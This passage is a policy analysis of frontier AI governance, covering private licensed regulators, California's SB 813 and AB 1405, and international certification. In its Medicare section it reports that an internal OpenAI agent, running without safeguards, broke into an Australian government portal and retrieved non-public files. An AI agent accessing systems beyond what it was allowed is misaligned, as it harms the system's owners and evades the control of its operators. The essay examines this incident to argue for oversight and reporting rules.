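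The department also has a good argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not Anthropic's chief executive, and commanders need to know that their equipment will work. However, "all lawful uses" restrains the department only as much as the law does. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance or weapons that choose their own targets, the ban would apply whichever company supplied the model. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the civil society group Global Partners Digital, argues for a more modest rule allowing companies to refuse unsafe uses or attach conditions to them. This would protect the next company that refused, but the department could still look for one that agreed.

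Anthropic's refusal did turn a contract negotiation into a public argument, and the California ruling gives companies some protection when they criticize the government. Excluding Anthropic also has a disadvantage for the department, which the former officials say is still interested in Mythos, the company's model with advanced hacking skills. A refusal like this is most likely to succeed when the company has something that no rival can supply, and in AI that advantage may last only a few months.

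### The break-in at an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

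Most of the dates in the table come from e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges in chronological order. The exception is the September 1 meeting, which comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **June 19** | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
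| **August 12** | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| **September 1** | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up | 74 |
| **September 10** | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| **September 11** | Staff find the e-mail during a daily check | 84 |
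| **September 15** | The agency confirms that the portal had a security flaw | 88 |
| **About September 19** | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

A parliamentary committee already examining AI's effects on Australia questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on October 6. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which draws on the BBC's report, says he apologized and admitted that the company should have contacted ministers directly. Staff had seen the breach as a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. An Anthropic executive testified that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records of its models' activity and found no similar break-in at Australian government sites.

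The committee appears not to have published any findings by the start of December. The testimony and the released messages nevertheless establish that OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident, and that the Australian government was slow to pass the news upward after receiving it.

### Who had to tell Australia

No existing rule seems to have required OpenAI to notify Australia earlier. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies could decide whether to disclose such an incident. Australia's data-breach law mainly requires an organization to report the loss of personal information that it holds, but here OpenAI was the intruder, and apparently nobody lost personal information.

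California's SB 53 probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt and nothing made public so far shows that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it had applied, it would have required only a confidential report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which had no duty to tell anyone in Canberra.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of August 12, the news would have arrived on August 15 instead of September 10, cutting the delay from 83 days to 57. Most of the remaining time passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, so a rule that required developers to monitor their agents during training and testing might have saved more time than a strict deadline.

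OpenAI's quick improvement is the best argument for voluntary disclosure, but the company made its changes after a public scandal, and they do not bind any other developer. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and gives notice before it fully understands an incident. A week before the hearing, it had reported another break-in to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Kwon himself supported mandatory reporting.

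Australia plans to write its own rules. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled from other outlets' reports, the agent had broken no current law and the police had opened no investigation. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. It intends to create a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, and to require companies to report incidents by a deadline. It also intends to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing harm. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties. This is sensible because OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records. Computertrends reports that the plan also includes compulsory evaluation of open models.

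Like the EU's rules, a national law of this kind would rely mostly on the country's power to restrict access to its market. Australian inspectors could not enter an American research cluster without the company's consent or help from the US government, and the agent in this case was an internal one that OpenAI had never sold.

Detection would be difficult even if the company cooperated. Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself, but Services Australia did not know about the June breach until OpenAI told it. A developer that kept quiet might avoid even a large penalty unless someone inside the company spoke up. At OpenAI, that person would probably be in California, where SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who handle critical risks.

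## Ways to combine private, state, national and international rules

When a developer keeps quiet about a dangerous model, only people with access to the developer's systems can discover the danger. Few governments have enough experts to inspect those systems themselves, and a private auditor cannot force a developer to act on what it finds. Governments could combine private expertise with state authority by licensing private regulators. They could also turn companies' own best practices into law, or set up an international body to check how well each country regulates its developers.

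### Private regulators with a public license

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures cannot write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. But if legislatures leave the job to industry bodies, people whom nobody elected decide how much risk the public has to accept. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose a market in regulation. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a market would regulate.) It would work like this:

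1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result.
3. Every company in the field must hire one of them, but can switch to another.
4. The regulator sets technical requirements, monitors its clients and, if the government has authorized it, fines them.
5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licenses.

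The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the license conditions are meant to keep safety at the level the government chose. For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark describe firms that would test whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Each developer would have to hire such a firm by a set date. A government group of experts would license only firms whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe in this respect, and could demand more as testing improved.

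*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) borrows much of this design but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license the private regulators. Each regulator would write its own safety and security standards, audit its clients once a year and certify those that met them. Nobody could then sue a certified developer over harm that users caused by misusing its models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during internal testing.

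Ball expects developers to want this protection because American judges and juries, who lack technical expertise, might otherwise set the first AI safety standards through individual lawsuits. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company for carrying a swindler's calls.

But under Ball's full protection, the victims of a biological attack planned with a certified model might get nothing from its developer. He also suggests a version in which the protection weakens or ends above a set number of deaths or amount of property damage, such as $500 million. That version is much better for preventing a catastrophe, because the developer still has something to lose in the worst cases.

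### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's plan. The May 2025 version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators removed the commission and its standards on August 24, 2026. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the removal in a letter the next day.

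Governor Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, and a companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day. The table compares the two laws with the proposals.

| | Compulsory market (Hadfield and Clark) | Voluntary scheme (Ball) | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must developers hire a private regulator or auditor?** | Yes | No | No |
| **What a developer gains** | It complies with the law | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | Evidence that may help it in court |
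| **Who sets the safety goal** | Government | Private regulators, with a commission overseeing them | Neither law sets one |
| **How a regulator or auditor loses its status** | It fails the government's tests | It is negligent, for example by ignoring violations | It breaks the rules on auditors |

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations and how they can lose that status. An organization may take money from a developer it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must report to the state each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance, but the law does not require it to report its findings on any particular company.

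AB 1405 is stricter, but only toward auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, auditors will have to register before checking whether a company has the AI controls that state law requires. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. They must keep their records for ten years. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

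The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require the auditor to tell the state, even if it finds that a model could cause a catastrophe. This is the biggest weakness of the two laws, and legislators could fix it by adding one sentence.

The Business Software Alliance argued that California was choosing auditors before deciding which AI systems needed an audit. It also pointed out that SB 813 does not require auditors to have any experience of auditing AI, though the agency can still add that requirement to its criteria. Setting up the system early also makes sense, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and qualified auditors will be scarce. But Senator McNerney's office overstated the law by saying it establishes independent evaluations of AI, since no developer has to undergo one.

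### Competition by leniency

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. An agency that gave low ratings could lose the business to a rival, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. A developer that can choose its own regulator could likewise choose a lenient one.

Hadfield and Clark cite the rating agencies as a warning. They blame the agencies' failure on a lack of formal government oversight and on legal protection from liability for errors. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. The US aviation authority had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had too little money to supervise the company properly.

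Ball would deter leniency with a collective penalty. If the commission revoked a regulator's license, every client of that regulator would lose its legal protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient regulator would save a developer $5 million a year compared with a strict one, and that losing protection would cost the developer $100 million. The lenient regulator has four other clients. Each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a scandal that costs the regulator its license. The chance that at least one of them does so is

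1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8 percent.

The developer would therefore lose an average of about $7.8 million a year because of other companies' failures, and it would do better with a strict regulator that ran no such risk. If each client's chance of a scandal were only 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to $3.9 million, and the lenient regulator would be the better choice.

The threat to revoke a regulator's license must also be credible. If all the leading developers used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might be unwilling to do that. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. A regulator with three clients could lose a third of its income if it displeased one and that client left.

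Their safeguard is for the government to measure results. That works for car accidents, which are frequent, but it works badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose that a careful regulator's clients together have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 5 percent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second. If neither group caused a catastrophe in a decade, the government would therefore have little evidence of which regulator was lenient.

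A better test would give each regulator a model with a dangerous ability that officials already knew about, to see whether the regulator found it. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which officials try to break into systems that a private regulator has approved. Such tests could expose a careless regulator within weeks. However, the government would need skilled staff and a steady budget to run them, and a lack of both was part of the reason for wanting private regulators.

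Another weakness of Ball's plan is that its main reward is protection from lawsuits, which begin only after someone has suffered harm. A developer that doubts it will ever face a large lawsuit has little reason to join. Ball can reply that the yearly audits take place before any harm, and that certification would reassure corporate customers. The threat of compulsory regulation might also persuade some developers to join. But a developer could still leave the scheme when an auditor found something expensive to fix. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version is better for preventing a catastrophe, if developers cannot switch regulators while they have a serious finding against them.

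### Turning voluntary practice into law

The standards that regulators apply could start as safety practices that companies and professions develop voluntarily. The government would then select the practices that worked, write them as rules that an inspector could check, and punish any developer that broke them. This would extend good practice to developers that had not adopted it voluntarily.

A government can make existing guidelines binding, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did in 1977 when it required every laboratory in the city to follow the guidelines for recombinant DNA research. California's SB 53 is weaker because it requires each large developer to follow its own safety framework, so one company's legal duties can be much looser than another's. AB 1405 borrows from industry more directly by requiring auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist,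 so a private body could change what the law requires by revising its standard.

Ball argues for this order of events in *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He says that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems properly, and that governments should generally avoid pursuing goals they cannot define. He argues that private bodies can experiment and correct their mistakes faster than governments can. The government might later write the best of their practices into law, as he says it has often done in American history.

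He compares much of today's AI policy to arguing about environmental permits on a spaceship bound for Mars, when the colonists should be working out how to get food and water. One reader replied that permits would quickly become a priority if someone planned to poison the colony's water. The reply is fair, because some AI rules exist to prevent deaths and legislators cannot wait for every experiment to finish.

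The other danger is the regulatory capture that Sacks saw in Amodei's plan. Established companies may recommend safeguards that new rivals would struggle to afford, but they may also recommend weak ones.

A law could make weak practice permanent. Suppose five developers wait 0, 0, 7, 14 and 30 days after training a new model before using it to help build a more capable one. The average wait is 10.2 days, but a legislature makes the median, seven days, the legal minimum.

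| | Waiting periods in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the law** | 0, 0, 7, 14, 30 | 10.2 |
| **After the law, if careful developers keep their habits** | 7, 7, 7, 14, 30 | 13 |
| **After the law, if everyone does the minimum** | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |

The law might still reduce the risk of a catastrophe in the last case, because the two developers that had not waited may have been the most dangerous. But if seven days is too short to find a serious fault, all five developers can now cite the law to claim they did enough.

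A government can limit this problem by deciding the goal itself and asking companies only how to reach it. It can also invite critics to help write the standard. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. Competitors have some reason to expose a rule that favors one of them, although they could all agree on a weak rule. Elected officials can then add what the profession left out, as Cambridge's councilors did.

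A precise standard is easier to enforce, but it may measure the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe how a Chinese standards body turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. Developers must have at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled. If a tester asked all 500, the model could answer 25 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are merely offensive, but even one answer that explained how to spread a deadly virus could be too many.

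Legislatures also cannot rely on voluntary practice for rules that no company would adopt by choice. They could copy a developer's tests, its reporting channel or Anthropic's 14-day wait, but they would have to write their own procedure for letting outsiders halt a model against the company's wishes, because no frontier developer has adopted one.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A US law based on best practice in California would still not bind a developer in Beijing. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, such as countries, that meet international standards. Robert Trager is also one of Emery-Xu's co-authors.

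Each country would license and supervise its own developers, and an international organization would check whether it did so properly. Other countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from countries without a certificate. Governments would have an economic reason to regulate their developers well, without having to let foreign officials run their AI industries.

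GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* models its plan on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. The aviation body sets standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines. If a country supervises its airlines badly, other countries may then restrict those airlines' flights.

Aviation is an encouraging precedent but an easier case, because a plane has to land where officials can inspect it. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a shirt whether AI designed it or scheduled the factory's machines. If importing countries applied the ban to every product made with the help of AI, they might have to ban nearly everything from an uncertified country. They could start with a narrower list, such as online AI services and software built on frontier models, though this would not stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

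Market access must also be worth more to a country than lax rules. Suppose that a country gains $100 billion a year from exports that use AI, and expects to gain $40 billion a year by regulating its developers loosely. If members of the scheme buy a share *s* of those exports, the threat works when

*s* × $100 billion > $40 billion,

so members must buy more than 40 percent. The first few members would have little influence and would pay more for their own imports. A government that expected AI to bring it a decisive military lead might value that lead at far more than $40 billion, and then even a complete ban might not change its mind.

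Supporters can reply that many countries have no hope of such a lead and badly need export markets, so certification could stop them from becoming havens for careless developers. It could also influence the United States and China if both wanted to sell AI to the same large group of customers. Members might also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries, which would pressure those countries sooner than a ban on finished goods would.

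The plan covers only civilian AI, which seriously limits its ability to prevent a catastrophe. A certified country could apply strict rules to its companies while its army built something more dangerous. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found recurring exemptions for defense and national security across the jurisdictions it examined. It left military rules out of its count, partly because governments often do not publish them. Outsiders, including any international inspector, therefore cannot tell whether a country has secret military rules or none.

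A looser alternative is a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that each handle part of the problem. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed this approach to AI in 2024. One body might assess scientific evidence, another might write technical standards, and a small group of countries might control chip exports. Governments could start whichever parts they agreed on, and the others would continue if one collapsed. But no single institution would be responsible for noticing gaps between them, and a country could choose the bodies with the weakest requirements.

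Hadfield and Clark suggest a way for private regulators to connect countries without a treaty. In their example, seven firms regulate facial recognition. Canada licenses all seven, Japan accepts six of them and the United Arab Emirates accepts four. A company that hires a firm accepted by all three countries can sell in all of them, while each government keeps its own goals. This could save developers a lot of duplicated work. This approach would put less pressure on a country with lax rules than certification would, because nobody would ban its goods.

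Ball is more doubtful about global governance and saw "no path" to it in 2025. He thinks America should build a working system at home that other countries could copy when an opportunity arises. That is sensible preparation, but a system designed around American lawsuits would be hard to copy in countries where people rarely sue.

### A dangerous model and a close rival

Suppose that in 2029 an auditor finds that an unreleased American model can shut down a power grid without human help, which exceeds the danger threshold in the developer's safety framework. Nobody has been hurt, and a Chinese rival is four months behind. The table shows what would happen under each design and under California's laws on auditors.

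| | Who learns of the finding | Who can order a stop | Who can reach the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** | The developer | Only the developer | Nobody |
| **Ball's voluntary scheme** | The developer and its private regulator; the commission if it investigates | Only the developer, though it could lose its legal protection | Nobody |
| **Compulsory market** | The same, and the government if the license requires a report | The private regulator, if the government has given it that power | Any country where the rival sells and must hire a licensed regulator |
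| **Voluntary practice made law** | The government, if the law requires a report | The government, if legislators have added that power | Nobody, unless China adopts a similar law |
| **Certification of countries** | The American regulator, if national law requires a report | The American regulator, if national law allows it | The Chinese government, which could lose its certificate if it did nothing |

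Under California's laws, the state might learn of the finding later, from one of the summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 requires. The finding would not count as a critical incident, because the model has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer. The executives would therefore decide whether to continue, knowing that a rival was close behind. They could stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but they could lose their lead if they paused for long.

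Ball's scheme adds some pressure, because the private regulator could withdraw certification and expose the developer to lawsuits over the misuse of models it already sells. A developer that expected the new model to earn more than those lawsuits would cost could still carry on. A regulator in Hadfield and Clark's market could forbid further work if the government had authorized it to do so, but it would risk losing a large client. The power to halt a model would therefore be safer with an official whose salary did not depend on the developer.

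A law based on voluntary practice could require the auditor to warn that official, as the FRONTIER Act would, and could let the official suspend the model. American law can handle the case up to this point without help from abroad.

The rival is harder to deal with. Under certification, the international organization would probably never see the auditor's report, because its job is to check regulators. It would be too slow if it started to examine China's rules only after the American discovery. If it took 90 days to investigate and its members took another 60 to impose an import ban, the ban would begin on day 150, about a month after the rival had reached the same danger threshold.

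Certification would be much more useful if China already had a certificate and enforced the same threshold. China's regulator would then stop the rival's model when it became equally dangerous, around day 120. The American developer could stop on the first day without expecting the rival to overtake it, and the two countries could use the time to work on a common solution. Each would still need a way to confirm that the other had stopped. If either government moved its model into a military program, the certificate would no longer cover it.
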